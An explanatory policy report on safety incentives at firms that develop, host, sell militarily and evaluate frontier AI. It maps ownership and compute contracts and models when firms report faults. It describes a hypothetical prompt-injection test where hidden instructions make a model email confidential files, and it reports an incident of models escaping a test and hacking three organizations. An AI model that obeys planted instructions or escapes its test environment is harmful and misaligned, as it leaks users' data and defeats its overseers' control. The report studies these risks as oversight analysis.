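# Safety incentives when one firm develops frontier AI, hosts it, sells it to the military and evaluates it

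## The four roles and the question their combination raises

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. Companies train these models, run them in data centers, test them for dangerous behavior and, increasingly, supply them to defense ministries. Separate companies can fill these four roles, but some now fill two or three, and some fill all four. An integrated firm is one that fills two or more of the roles, directly or through companies it controls.

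When an integrated firm says its model is safe, the people who tested it may work for the company that built the model, owns the machines it runs on and has a military customer waiting for delivery. Regulators, procurement officers, auditors and board members therefore need to decide how far they can rely on the firm's statement and what to ask for before they do.

### What each role does

A frontier developer trains models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, counts a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the state of the art, and defines developers as companies that train such systems from scratch or significantly extend what they can do. California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, instead applies to anyone who uses more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model (reproduced in the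 AGORA legislation database as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A company that only trained models would have mixed incentives in safety testing. It would want to learn early of any fault that could drive customers away or lead to a lawsuit, but it would also want the test finished by launch day.

A cloud host owns the data centers where a model trains or serves users. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four things a host can do for safety: protect the model from theft, record how much computing power each customer uses, verify what customers are doing, and cut off customers who break the rules. A host can probably use billing and hardware data to tell a training run from ordinary use and estimate its size, but it cannot check whether the customer ran a particular safety test without the customer's code and data. A company that only rented out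 machines would want to know whether a customer's model threatened its equipment, its other customers or its legal position. A customer's missed launch date would cost it some rent, unless someone else was waiting for the machines.

A defense contractor supplies the model to a military customer. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with four frontier developers for AI agents to use in warfighting, intelligence and business systems. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), based on records obtained through a lawsuit, showed that the developers do more than sell software. They also build prototypes, receive briefings on military operations, advise on strategy and forecast the risks of their own future models. A later amendment lets one of them post engineers to combatant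 commands. By May 2026, the Pentagon had agreements with seven companies to put AI on classified networks, according to *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026). A contractor that bought its model from another firm would want it tested in conditions like those in the field, with the customer's own users and network. It would press the developer hard about faults the customer would notice, and perhaps less hard about others.

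An evaluator tests the model for dangerous behavior, such as helping with a cyberattack or evading human control, and judges whether the precautions are good enough. In-house evaluation is testing by the developer's own staff. An outside evaluator is a tester or auditor that is not part of the developer, though that alone does not make it independent. A company that only does testing depends on its reputation for finding problems, so it would want time, deep access and the freedom to publish. It would also want repeat business, which gives it a reason to please whoever pays.

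Brundage and colleagues point out that a company's own statements draw on inside access but lack credibility, while outside assessors are credible but often have too little access. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers know which safety problems arose during development and how their models did on internal tests, and they leave much of this undisclosed.

### Conflict of interest

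When one company holds all four roles, these wishes conflict. The tester, who should take as long as the test needs, has the same employer as the people who promised the launch date. This is a conflict of interest, meaning that someone's duty to judge honestly competes with their stake in the result.

Medicine, where doctors and researchers often have financial ties to drug companies, has a careful account of conflicts of interest. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* distinguishes a primary interest, such as the welfare of patients, from a secondary interest, such as money or professional standing. A conflict of interest is a set of circumstances that creates a risk of the secondary interest getting undue weight. The conflict exists whether or not anyone gives in to it, so even a scrupulously honest person can have one. The secondary interest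 is not shameful in itself, since companies exist to earn money.

The committee argues that outsiders can rarely establish motives, especially those behind an institution's decision, and that a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. People with a conflict of interest therefore can't settle the matter by saying, as they often do, that money would never sway them. They have a stronger case when they ask to be judged on their decisions rather than their finances, but most people who depend on a decision can't judge it, and the experts who can may do so only after the damage is done. Many decisions are also close calls, with good reasons on several sides. Frontier AI testing involves decisions like this. There is no settled standard for whether a model that misbehaves in one trial out of a hundred is fit for release, so a stake in the result can tip the decision even if no one lies.

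The committee treats conflicts of obligation separately. In these, two duties conflict, as when a doctor must keep a contagious patient's secret and also protect the people around that patient. A contractor that owes its military customer secrecy and owes the public a warning faces the same kind of conflict, and removing the profit motive would not resolve it.

### Looking, reporting and fixing

Acting safely involves deciding whether to look for a fault, whether to report it and whether to fix it. A firm can make one of these decisions well and another badly.

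In a hypothetical case, a firm that holds all four roles is a week from launching a model. It will serve the model to the public from its own data centers and supply a version to an army customer a month after launch. A tester gives the model ordinary office work that includes a document with hidden instructions. In 6 of 400 trials, the model follows those instructions and emails confidential files to an outside address.

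Six trials could reflect a glitch in the test setup or a more serious problem. Finding out would take several thousand more trials and most of the week, and someone has to decide whether to order them. If nobody orders them, the firm can truthfully state that it completed its planned tests and confirmed no serious fault. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) summarizes behavioral economics experiments on sharing money in which participants used uncertainty as an excuse for selfish choices while still appearing fair. Those participants were individuals in simple games, and a company has procedures that can require further testing. But the company faces the same kind of temptation to avoid finding out, even before there is any bad result to hide.

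Suppose the firm runs the trials and finds that the fault is real. The tester tells the head of testing, who may or may not tell the executive in charge of the launch. The news still has to reach the board, the cloud customers, the army and the regulator, and somebody can stop it at each step. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) listed some of the barriers to telling the US government at the time: nondisclosure agreements, no whistleblower protection for employees or contracted evaluators, and no clear office to receive a report. California has since filled part of that gap. SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, assigns the state's Office of Emergency Services to receive reports from developers and the public, and also provides for reports from employees.

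To deal with the fault, the firm can retrain the model, put a filter in front of it, switch off its access to e-mail or postpone the launch. These options differ greatly in cost and effectiveness. The firm can also launch as planned. Fixing the fault and reporting it are separate decisions. An engineer can patch it quietly, which protects the firm's own users but leaves other developers unaware of a weakness their models may share. The firm can also publish the 1.5 percent failure rate deep in a long document and ship the model without fixing it.

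A failure to look for faults is the hardest failure for an outsider to catch. A report is a document and a fix changes the product, but a test that nobody ordered leaves no trace. Failing to look also prevents reporting and repair, because nobody reports or repairs a fault they never confirmed.

### What the paperwork would show

Most of what outsiders learn comes from three kinds of document. A system card, published alongside a new model, describes the model's behavior, its risks and how the developer tested it. A frontier safety framework sets out in advance how a developer will test its models for severe risks and what it will do about them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, covers twelve companies that had published such a framework. An incident report informs an authority, a customer or the public that something has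 gone wrong. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed that its models had escaped a test and hacked three organizations, a week after a rival made a similar disclosure, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026).

The hypothetical e-mail fault could escape all of them. SB 53 requires a report within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident", or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the definition in the AGORA text covers actual harm, such as a death after loss of control, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, so a leak of dummy files in a test would not count. Large developers must also publish a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risk and what they found, which they can do in a system card. For a risk to be catastrophic,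 it must involve, among other conditions, more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over a billion dollars of damage, in one incident. A firm could reasonably conclude that an e-mail leak does not meet that threshold.

That leaves the safety framework, which may well set a threshold for faults of this kind. But the firm wrote that threshold and can change it. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of one developer's framework between February and May 2026, so an auditor has to establish which version was in force on launch day. Revising a framework is not a sign of bad faith in a fast-moving field, and SB 53 requires large developers to publish and justify material changes within 30 days.

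### Ownership and partnership

Some developers run their own data centers, and others, as Heim and colleagues note, have exclusive partnerships with a large cloud company. The two arrangements can look alike from outside, but they differ in who has control. SB 53 treats companies as affiliates when one controls the other or the same owner controls both, directly or through intermediaries, and it combines affiliates' revenue to determine whether a developer counts as large. In a partnership, shares, revenue sharing or long contracts for computing power link separate companies, but no one controls both.

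The chief executive of an integrated firm can postpone a launch with one order that binds the data centers, the military sales team and the test lab. If a partner owned the data centers, it might lose as much from the delay through its shares in the developer, which would give it a similar incentive to launch, yet it could not order the developer to retrain the model. But the partner's own board and lawyers could refuse to host the model, an outside check that the integrated firm lacks.

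### The case for integration and the case against it

When separate companies supply parts of an AI system, they can handle a fault badly. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example from healthcare. A supplier of speech-to-text software updates its model, and the new version mistranscribes a few medical terms spoken by doctors with certain accents. The errors enter patient records and then another company's model, which uses the records to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its warnings become less accurate, and hospitals stop using it. The speech supplier may never learn that its update caused the problem, and the sepsis company may not know that the speech supplier exists. One firm that owned the whole chain could see all of it. It would bear the cost of both the failures and the fixes, and it could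 impose staged releases and pre-release testing on its own authority.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives an economic reason to expect something similar. In this mathematical model, one developer sells AI access to several competing businesses and chooses how much to spend on safety before bargaining with them over fees. Safer AI saves the businesses money, but the developer captures only part of that gain through bargaining, so it may spend less than would be best for the industry. By the same logic, a developer that owned the businesses would keep the gain and have more reason to invest in safety. However, Tsoy models everyday errors such as toxic output and unqualified advice, not catastrophes. Competition in the model also generally pushes the downstream businesses to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profit, so separating them from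 the developer does not simply weaken safety.

One worry about integration is that it leaves fewer people in a position to object. In the hospital scenario, Hopkins and colleagues expect the integrated provider to have little incentive to admit fault. It can blame the hospital for misusing the product and choose repairs that suit its business, and nobody outside sees how it decides. An independent company running the patient records can watch both the changes in the models and the results on the ward, so it may catch a harmful update early, but integration removes this independent check. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams within a single developer to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to meet a release date. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, made a related objection to the Pentagon contracts.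 She told The Intercept that trusting companies to report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest, and that lives depend on the result.

Neither argument rests on much measurement. The support consists of a made-up hospital, a theorem about a simplified market, and expert judgment. But the arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different decisions. Integration helps most with fixing problems, which depends on seeing the whole system and having authority over it. The objection applies mainly to looking for problems and reporting them, which depend on someone who does not lose by bad news. The firm in the invented case may be better placed than anyone to repair the e-mail fault and still be an unreliable source on whether the fault exists.

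### The order of work

Judging such a firm first requires knowing who holds each role and who pays whom, through partnerships as well as ownership. These facts make it possible to work out what the firm gains or loses by finding, reporting and fixing a fault. The next step is to examine each role separately, starting with cloud hosting and defense contracts, then in-house tests and the choice of outside evaluators, including who selects and pays them. Safeguards range from rules that stop a contractor judging its own product to the separation of roles under antitrust law, and the final step is to combine them and check that they work.

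## Mapping who holds which role and who pays whom

No single document shows which of the four roles a company holds. A company may train its own models, own part of a second developer and rent machines to a third, and each fact may be in a different filing. Two stock market listings in 2026 made these facts much easier to find. SpaceX, the rocket company that now also owns the AI developer xAI, published its prospectus in May, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its *Form S-1* (2026) in October. Together, the filings disclosed contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars, including one between the two companies.

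### What to look up, and where

The steps go in this order because each one turns up names for the next.

1. List the legal entities. Contracts often name a subsidiary. Anthropic's prospectus names SpaceXAI as its supplier, for instance, but the company that files accounts is SpaceX. A company's prospectus (Form S-1 in the US) or annual report (Form 10-K) describes how its parts fit together.
2. Find out who owns shares, and whether the shares carry votes. The prospectus describes each class of share, and quarterly reports (Form 10-Q) update the count. The cover of SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) gives 8.2 billion Class A and 5.3 billion Class B shares, which is no guide to control without the number of votes per share.
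3. Find the compute contracts, and note the minimum payment, the end date and who can cancel. Search the supplier's filings as well as the customer's, including any Form 8-K, on which a US company reports a major event between its regular reports.
4. Find the revenue shares. A cloud company that sells another firm's model may keep part of the price, and the developer's accounts may show this only as a sales cost.
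5. Look for board seats, observer seats, and rights to advise or to get advance notice of decisions. The prospectus covers directors. Advisory rights tend to sit in private contracts, and a regulator's study may be the only public source on them.
6. Check defense awards. The buying department announces them in contract notices, which tend to give the contractor and the maximum value but little about the work.
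7. Read the system card of the exact model under review to see who tested it. If it names an outside tester, run that tester through the earlier steps too, since a developer or a cloud company may own part of it.

Every entry needs a date and a document beside it. These terms change within weeks.

### Seven firms in December 2026

In the table, "directly" means the firm or a company it controls does the work, and "stake" means the firm has a financial interest in a separate company that does. "Presumed" marks an entry that fits the firm's known business or published policies but still needs a current document to confirm it. "Unverified" marks an entry that needs checking before anyone relies on it.

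| Firm | Developer | Cloud host | Defense contractor | Evaluator of its own models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | Directly; also a stake in Anthropic | Directly | Directly (2025 award) | Presumed |
| Microsoft | Stake in Anthropic; stake in OpenAI as of January 2025; whether its own models are frontier is unverified | Directly | Unverified | Presumed |
| Amazon | Stake in Anthropic; whether its own models are frontier is unverified | Directly | Unverified | Presumed |
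| SpaceX (with xAI) | Directly | Directly | Directly (2025 award to xAI) | Presumed |
| Meta | Directly | Presumed | Unverified | Presumed |
| OpenAI | Directly | Unverified; Microsoft hosted it as of January 2025 | Directly (2025 award) | Presumed |
| Anthropic | Directly | Not yet; it has begun leasing data centers | 2025 award; current status unverified | Presumed |

SpaceX and Alphabet come closest to holding all four roles. In a prospectus passage quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX said it was training its Grok 5 model at one of its Colossus data centers while selling outside customers access to some of its capacity. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study by the US Federal Trade Commission, covers the hosting businesses of the three big cloud companies and notes that each also develops its own generative AI.

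Anthropic is moving toward the hosting role. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), it began signing leases around the end of September under a program called Anthropic Direct, with $125.2 billion of rent over five years. It will still be a tenant, because outside partners will find the sites and power and run the buildings.

The Pentagon's CDAO announced the 2025 awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July of that year. But Martin reported in May 2026 that the Pentagon's agreements on classified networks did not include Anthropic. SpaceX also has government business unrelated to AI models. Washington Technology's *SpaceX's biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* put its US government work at roughly a fifth of revenue, a figure not limited to the military.

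The last column has the weakest evidence. METR's list of companies with a published safety framework includes all seven firms or their AI units, so it is reasonable to start by assuming that they test their models in-house. Only the system card can show who tested a particular model, and this can vary between releases.

### What the FTC found inside three partnerships

The FTC study is still the most detailed account of these partnerships, though it covers them only up to January 2025. In January 2024 the FTC used its power under section 6(b) of the FTC Act to order Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Alphabet and Anthropic to answer written questions, and its staff read what the companies submitted through that September.

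Public reports at the time put Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at $13.75 billion, Amazon's in Anthropic at $8 billion and Google's in Anthropic at $2.55 billion. Amazon and Google reportedly held nonvoting shares. Microsoft had a right to some of OpenAI's profits, reportedly up to $92 billion, but FTC staff knew of no public disclosure of what kind of ownership it had. Press reports also said that in all three partnerships the cloud company received a share of the developer's revenue, including revenue from sales through the developer's own interface. Internal documents confirmed revenue sharing in more than one partnership, but the FTC redacted the details.

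The developers were to spend much of the invested money on their investors' cloud services. Anthropic had committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and at least $3 billion with Google, and OpenAI had committed "billions" to Microsoft. The staff called this circular spending. One cloud company had said publicly that separate teams negotiated the investment and the cloud contract, but the staff found documents suggesting that several of the companies saw the two as linked. One cloud company listed the large spending commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. Another reasoned that it had little to lose because it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if the developer ran out of money.

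The exclusivity terms matter most for safety because they affect the launch decision. At least one partnership effectively required the developer to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good as those it sold itself. FTC staff read this to mean that the developer could not release a new model on its own before launching it on the partner's cloud. A cloud company with no vote could therefore have a contractual interest in the release schedule.

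Consultation rights were looser. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft held an observer seat on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and a spokesperson said then that it would keep receiving information from OpenAI. One person had also sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. The staff cautioned that the companies had used such rights to very different degrees.

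The cloud companies also gained access to sensitive information, which, depending on the partnership, could include the developer's intellectual property, model performance, finances, and customers' usage. Some agreements may have let the companies place engineers in each other's offices. The FTC staff worried that the cloud companies would use what they learned to build competing products. Auditors have reason to question these partners, because a partner that sees a model's performance data may know about a fault before the public does.

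### The terms in 2026

Anthropic's ties to the cloud companies have since grown a great deal. The minimum payments in the next table come from an amended prospectus of November 2, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) is the source for the ownership and financing terms, except Amazon's total, which comes from *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (EconoTimes, 2026), and Microsoft's figure, which comes from *Anthropic IPO Preview* (AllMind).

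| Cloud company | Least that Anthropic must spend | What the cloud company has put in or offered |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | About $10.0 billion of nonvoting shares under a March 2026 agreement; up to $20 billion more on conditions; ownership cap of 14.99 percent |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | $18 billion by June 2026; up to $15 billion more on conditions; ownership cap of 12 percent |
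| Microsoft | $44.9 billion, November 2026 to June 2033 | Commitment of up to $5 billion, announced in November 2025 |

The three minimums add up to $276.2 billion, about 31 percent of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic has committed to computing and infrastructure. It owes the money whether or not it uses the machines. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, with some exceptions. It can leave any of the three contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it, though it can also cancel capacity that Microsoft never delivers. Anthropic also has a separate order for Google's own AI chips between 2028 and 2031, which it expects to cost $125 billion to $150 billion.

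Anthropic can afford its computing and infrastructure costs for now. Sean reports that they came to $9.86 billion in the third quarter, or 58% of its $16.96 billion revenue. Another $69.8 billion of commitments falls due within the 12 months after September, but the company held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments.

The new financing comes with conditions. Zinner explains that Google's $20 billion depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months, and that Google can defer the money if revenue misses its targets. Amazon's $15 billion arrives $5 billion at a time as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. A long delay to a major model could in principle cost Anthropic financing as well as sales. The risk looks small today, since Anthropic says it has historically beaten the revenue targets.

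Anthropic also receives money through the cloud companies, each of which runs a marketplace where its customers can use models from several developers. These marketplaces brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to EconoTimes. That is about $7.8 billion of $16.3 billion, including the cloud companies' cut. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic counts the customer's full payment as revenue and books the cut as a sales and marketing cost.

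Amazon, Google and Microsoft therefore supply Anthropic with computing, invest in it and sell its models. As Forlini notes, they are also its customers and competitors. Anthropic warned investors that the three companies might put their own computing needs first and might learn things about its business that help them compete with it.

The study's account of Microsoft and OpenAI is nearly two years old and also needs to be updated using Microsoft's latest quarterly report and anything OpenAI has filed since.

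### A worked example: Anthropic's payments to SpaceX

In May 2026, SpaceX told investors that Anthropic had agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity through May 2029. That is $15 billion a year, or about 80 percent of SpaceX's 2025 revenue, which Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* reported from the prospectus as $18.67 billion.

The 80 percent measures the contract's size against SpaceX's 2025 revenue, which came in before the contract existed. It is not Anthropic's share of SpaceX's income. Adding a full year of payments to the 2025 total would make that share about 45 percent. According to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*, a buyer that SpaceX called only "Customer B", apparently Anthropic, accounted for just 19.5 percent of SpaceX's $7.8 billion revenue in the second quarter of 2026. SpaceX charged a reduced fee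 in May and June while it brought the machines into service.

Under the May terms, either side could leave the three-year contract on 90 days' notice, so at any moment SpaceX could count on only about three months of payments, or $3.75 billion. The full term, at $1.25 billion a month, would bring in $45 billion.

By October these terms were out of date. Zinner reports that Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX into 2029. Payments would reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, which Anthropic expected in December. That is $37 billion a year, twice SpaceX's 2025 revenue. Neither side can cancel before early 2027, and after that the 90-day notice applies again.

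SpaceX and Anthropic depend on each other. Three months of Anthropic's payments at the new rate come to $9.3 billion, nearly as much as Anthropic spent on all its computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. Google also rents from SpaceX, at $920 million a month from October (Cape Fear Advisors, *SpaceX, Adding It Up*). SpaceX, which trains its own frontier model, can now expect about $4 billion a month from these two rivals. Its AI revenue reached $7.6 billion in the third quarter, overtaking that of Starlink, its satellite internet business (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*).

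### How maps go wrong

Someone who reads only one side's filings will miss ties. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus of November 10 with what its suppliers, investors and hosts had filed that year. It found 18 ties, counting an investment and a supply contract with the same company as two. Both sides named only 4 of the ties, Anthropic alone named 8, the other company alone named 4, and neither named 2. The prospectus doesn't mention Akamai, a smaller cloud company to which Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion, and Alphabet's filings call Anthropic "a private company".

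Every supplier for which Anthropic's business is worth at least 39 percent of revenue named Anthropic somewhere in its 2026 filings. Alphabet and Microsoft, for which it is worth about 4 and 2 percent, did not, though Amazon did at 1.5 percent. Companies generally have to disclose what is important to their own investors, and even a contract of over $100 billion can be routine for Alphabet. The missing ties are therefore most likely to appear in the smaller partner's filings.

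A list of shareholders can also leave out the largest investment. Amazon lent Anthropic money through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. Zinner reports that $6.2 billion of these notes have not converted, because converting them would push Amazon over its 12 percent cap. They carry no votes and don't appear as shares, but at the end of September Amazon valued them at $146.2 billion, compared with $92.5 billion for its shares. Anthropic valued the same notes at $130.5 billion on the same day. Cape Fear Advisors expected some gap, since the two companies measure from different positions, but could not explain one of $15.7 billion. Both valuations far exceed the $18 billion that Amazon put in, so a map that records only money invested will badly understate what Amazon stands to lose.

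Amazon and Google can each waive their own ownership cap, Zinner notes, so the caps are less binding than they look. Google also had an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares at the offering price. Anthropic went public in November and raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Later filings should show whether Google used the option, and until then the map should list it only as an option. News reports are a poor substitute for filings here. In October, KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic* gave Amazon's investment as "at least $13 billion", when the figures in Amazon's own quarterly report added up to $18 billion.

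Redaction causes a different kind of error, which is to guess whether a term applies to a particular partnership. To protect trade secrets, the FTC staff combined or anonymized much of what they found, so many findings concern "at least one" partnership. These findings don't show, for example, whether the rule on simultaneous launches applies to Anthropic and Amazon. A regulator or a large customer can ask each company whether it has such a term, and the map should include any answer or refusal to answer.

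Influence without votes is the hardest kind to map. On paper, Anthropic's investors have very little influence. Its cloud partners hold shares with almost no voting rights. A company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, and most of the board is elected by a trust whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. None of the cloud companies could order Anthropic to launch a model, so these ties count as partnerships rather than integration.

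The usual legal tests for insiders are also based on votes. As Cape Fear Advisors point out, Anthropic's largest business relationships therefore fall outside the parts of the prospectus on major shareholders and related parties. A board member who read only those parts would not learn that companies without votes supply much of Anthropic's computing power, handle almost half its sales and have conditionally promised it up to $35 billion more. A useful map records each partner's votes, what the partner could withhold and how soon it could do so.

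## Working out whether the firm gains from finding, reporting and fixing a fault

Contracts and filings show who would lose money if a launch were delayed. A regulator or auditor can combine those losses with a guess at how likely a hidden fault is to be discovered, and estimate whether a firm is better off admitting the fault or hiding it.

### When reporting pays

Suppose the firm already knows about the fault. If it reports the fault, it has to hold back the release and repair the model. The delay cost, D, is everything the firm loses over all its roles while customers wait, and F is the cost of the fix. If it keeps quiet, it loses nothing unless the fault comes to light anyway, through an accident, an outside test or a whistleblower. The chance of that is the discovery probability, q. Discovery would cost the firm L in lawsuits, lost customers and damaged equipment, plus a penalty, P,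 for having known. A firm that cares only about money reports the fault when

D + F < q(L + P)

The figures in this example, which uses the hypothetical e-mail fault, are invented and in millions of dollars. Reporting the fault costs a stand-alone developer 50, made up of 40 for the delay and 10 for the fix. Hiding it carries a 10 percent chance of discovery, which would bring a loss of 600 and a penalty of 100. Hiding therefore costs 70 on average, so the developer reports the fault.

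Now suppose the developer also owns the data centers and sells to the army. The delay costs 150, made up of 40 from the late launch, 50 from idle machines and 60 from the late army delivery. L rises to 1,000 because the firm could also lose its cloud customers and the army contract. If nothing else changes, reporting costs 160 and hiding the fault costs 110, so the integrated firm hides it.

The integrated firm hides the fault even though the fault could hurt it more than it could hurt the stand-alone developer. If the firm reports the fault, it pays the delay cost for certain, but if it hides the fault, it suffers the loss only one time in ten. It therefore takes ten extra dollars of possible loss to offset one extra dollar of delay cost. Integration added 110 to the delay cost and only 400 to the loss. If it had raised the loss to 2,000, hiding the fault would cost 210 and the firm would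 report it. Integration can make a firm more or less likely to report a fault, depending on the firm and the fault.

The chance of discovery matters just as much. The integrated firm does better by reporting the fault if that chance is above 160 divided by 1,100, or about 14.5 percent. At 20 percent, hiding the fault has an expected cost of 220, compared with 160 for reporting it, so the firm reports it. Auditors will rarely know the true chance of discovery, but they can calculate the threshold from the other figures and ask whether the true chance is likely to be higher. The delay cost needs the most careful estimate, since some computing contracts in recent filings are worth billions of dollars a month.

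The rule treats reporting and fixing together, although a firm can do either alone. If patching a fault after launch costs 10 and causes no delay, the firm will pay for the patch but has no financial reason to tell anyone about the fault. If a mention deep in a long document counts as reporting, the firm avoids the penalty, and the expected cost of launching on time falls from 110 to 100. That is less than the cost of hiding the fault or delaying the launch to fix it. An auditor therefore still needs to check what a firm did after disclosing a fault.

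### When it pays not to look

Nobody can punish a firm for hiding a fault it never found, so a firm that skips the test risks only qL, which is 100 for the integrated firm. If that firm tests and finds the fault, reporting it costs 160 and hiding it costs 110. Skipping the test therefore saves the firm at least 10, plus the cost of the test.

The stand-alone developer, by contrast, gains from testing. If the fault is present, not knowing about it costs the developer $60 million, while finding and reporting it costs $50 million, so testing saves $10 million. If 30 percent of models had the fault, the test would save $3 million on average, and the developer would pay up to that amount for it.

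| Invented case ($ millions) | Report and fix: D + F | Know and hide: q(L + P) | Never look: qL | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone developer | 50 | 70 | 60 | Report and fix |
| Integrated firm | 160 | 110 | 100 | Never look |
| Integrated, q = 20% | 160 | 220 | 200 | Report and fix |
| Integrated, L = 2,000 | 160 | 210 | 200 | Report and fix |
| Integrated, P = 700 | 160 | 170 | 100 | Never look |

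The last row shows that a heavy penalty for concealment can discourage a firm from looking for faults. With a penalty of 700, hiding a known fault costs 170, so a firm that knows of one will report it. But ignorance still costs only 100, so learning of the fault now leaves the firm 60 worse off, up from 10. The firm can gain from testing only when D + F is less than qL, whatever the value of P. For the integrated firm, this requires a discovery probability above 16 percent. Between 14.5 and 16 percent, it would report a fault it found by chance but would prefer not to search for one.

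The firm has more reason to look for faults and report them when they are more likely to be discovered anyway, or when it stands to lose more from them. A penalty for skipping a required test would also help, because the firm would lose more by not knowing about faults. Legal protection for good-faith outside testers, which Brundage and colleagues propose, would help by making discovery more likely.

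A reporting law may increase a vendor's safety effort less than its text suggests. In the formal model in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), the increase is proportional to the chance that an incident reaches the regulator in usable form, multiplied by the penalty the vendor could then face. If the law covers few incidents or the regulator rarely follows up, the increase is close to zero. Liability for the harm itself has a more direct effect in that model, because it doesn't depend on evidence that the vendor controls.

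Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, analyze the same problem with a fuller model, in which each firm can pay to learn how much harm its product is likely to cause. If disclosure is voluntary, firms publish good results and withhold bad ones. A duty to disclose prevents this, which makes the information less valuable to firms, so fewer of them pay for it. The duty is clearly better when firms already have the information, but because it also reduces testing, either rule can be better for society overall.

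The duty would have no such side effect if the government could order exactly the right tests, but regulators know too little to do that well. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of US bicycle rules, which require manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one.

Enforcement can have the same side effect. In a working paper by Dahm, González and Porteiro, an agency spends money to catch and fine firms that withhold information. Stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also makes firms search less. By contrast, in Shavell's earlier model, from *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), sellers who may keep quiet spend too much on information, and a duty to disclose benefits society. But that model is about a sale between two parties, and an AI fault can also hurt people outside the sale, so extra testing is less likely to be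 a waste.

Companies get advice to avoid creating records of danger. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes legal guidance warning that an engineer's e-mail to a supervisor about a design problem may later implicate the company. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), on insurance for AI agents, reports evidence from cyber insurance that companies suppress investigation findings because the findings could prove negligence. Neither work measures how often AI developers avoid creating such records or suppress findings.

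*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) is more optimistic, concluding from case studies that transparency reduces the legal exposure of responsible developers. In cybersecurity, for instance, coordinated disclosure gives a company time to patch a weakness before the public hears of it. If reporting brings such benefits, they should be subtracted from D + F, and the integrated firm would need a benefit of more than 50 to gain from reporting a known fault. A developer with a careful testing record could plausibly gain that much, but one whose records show that it found a danger and launched anyway has much less to gain.

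### Why common ownership can make a firm more careful

L is larger for the integrated firm because more of the harm falls on businesses it owns. The idea goes back to *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960). If a rancher's cattle trample a neighbor's crops, the two can in principle bargain over a fence, but bargaining takes time and money, and someone has to check that both sides keep to the deal. A person who owned both the cattle and the crops would need no deal, because they would bear both the damage and the cost of the fence.

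Coase thought common ownership was most likely to help when a contract would have to run for years and describe the harm in great detail, such as the amount and kind of noise or smell. AI faults fit that description well, because a developer and a cloud host could hardly list in advance every way a future model might misbehave.

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, define ownership as the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. If a publisher's contract with a printer doesn't mention a second print run, the printer decides whether to do one, because it owns the press. Similarly, if a hosting contract doesn't mention a new kind of fault, the developer may have to negotiate with the owner of the servers before anyone can slow the model down or move it. An integrated firm can give the order itself, which may make the fix cheaper and the delay shorter.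 The invented figures include neither benefit and keep F at 10 for both firms.

Grossman and Hart are less convinced that ownership gives a firm better information. They assume that one company can audit another in any way that a parent can audit its subsidiary, although they allow that a contract may leave the right to audit unspecified. Partners that write audit rights into their contracts can therefore see some of what an integrated firm sees across its own businesses.

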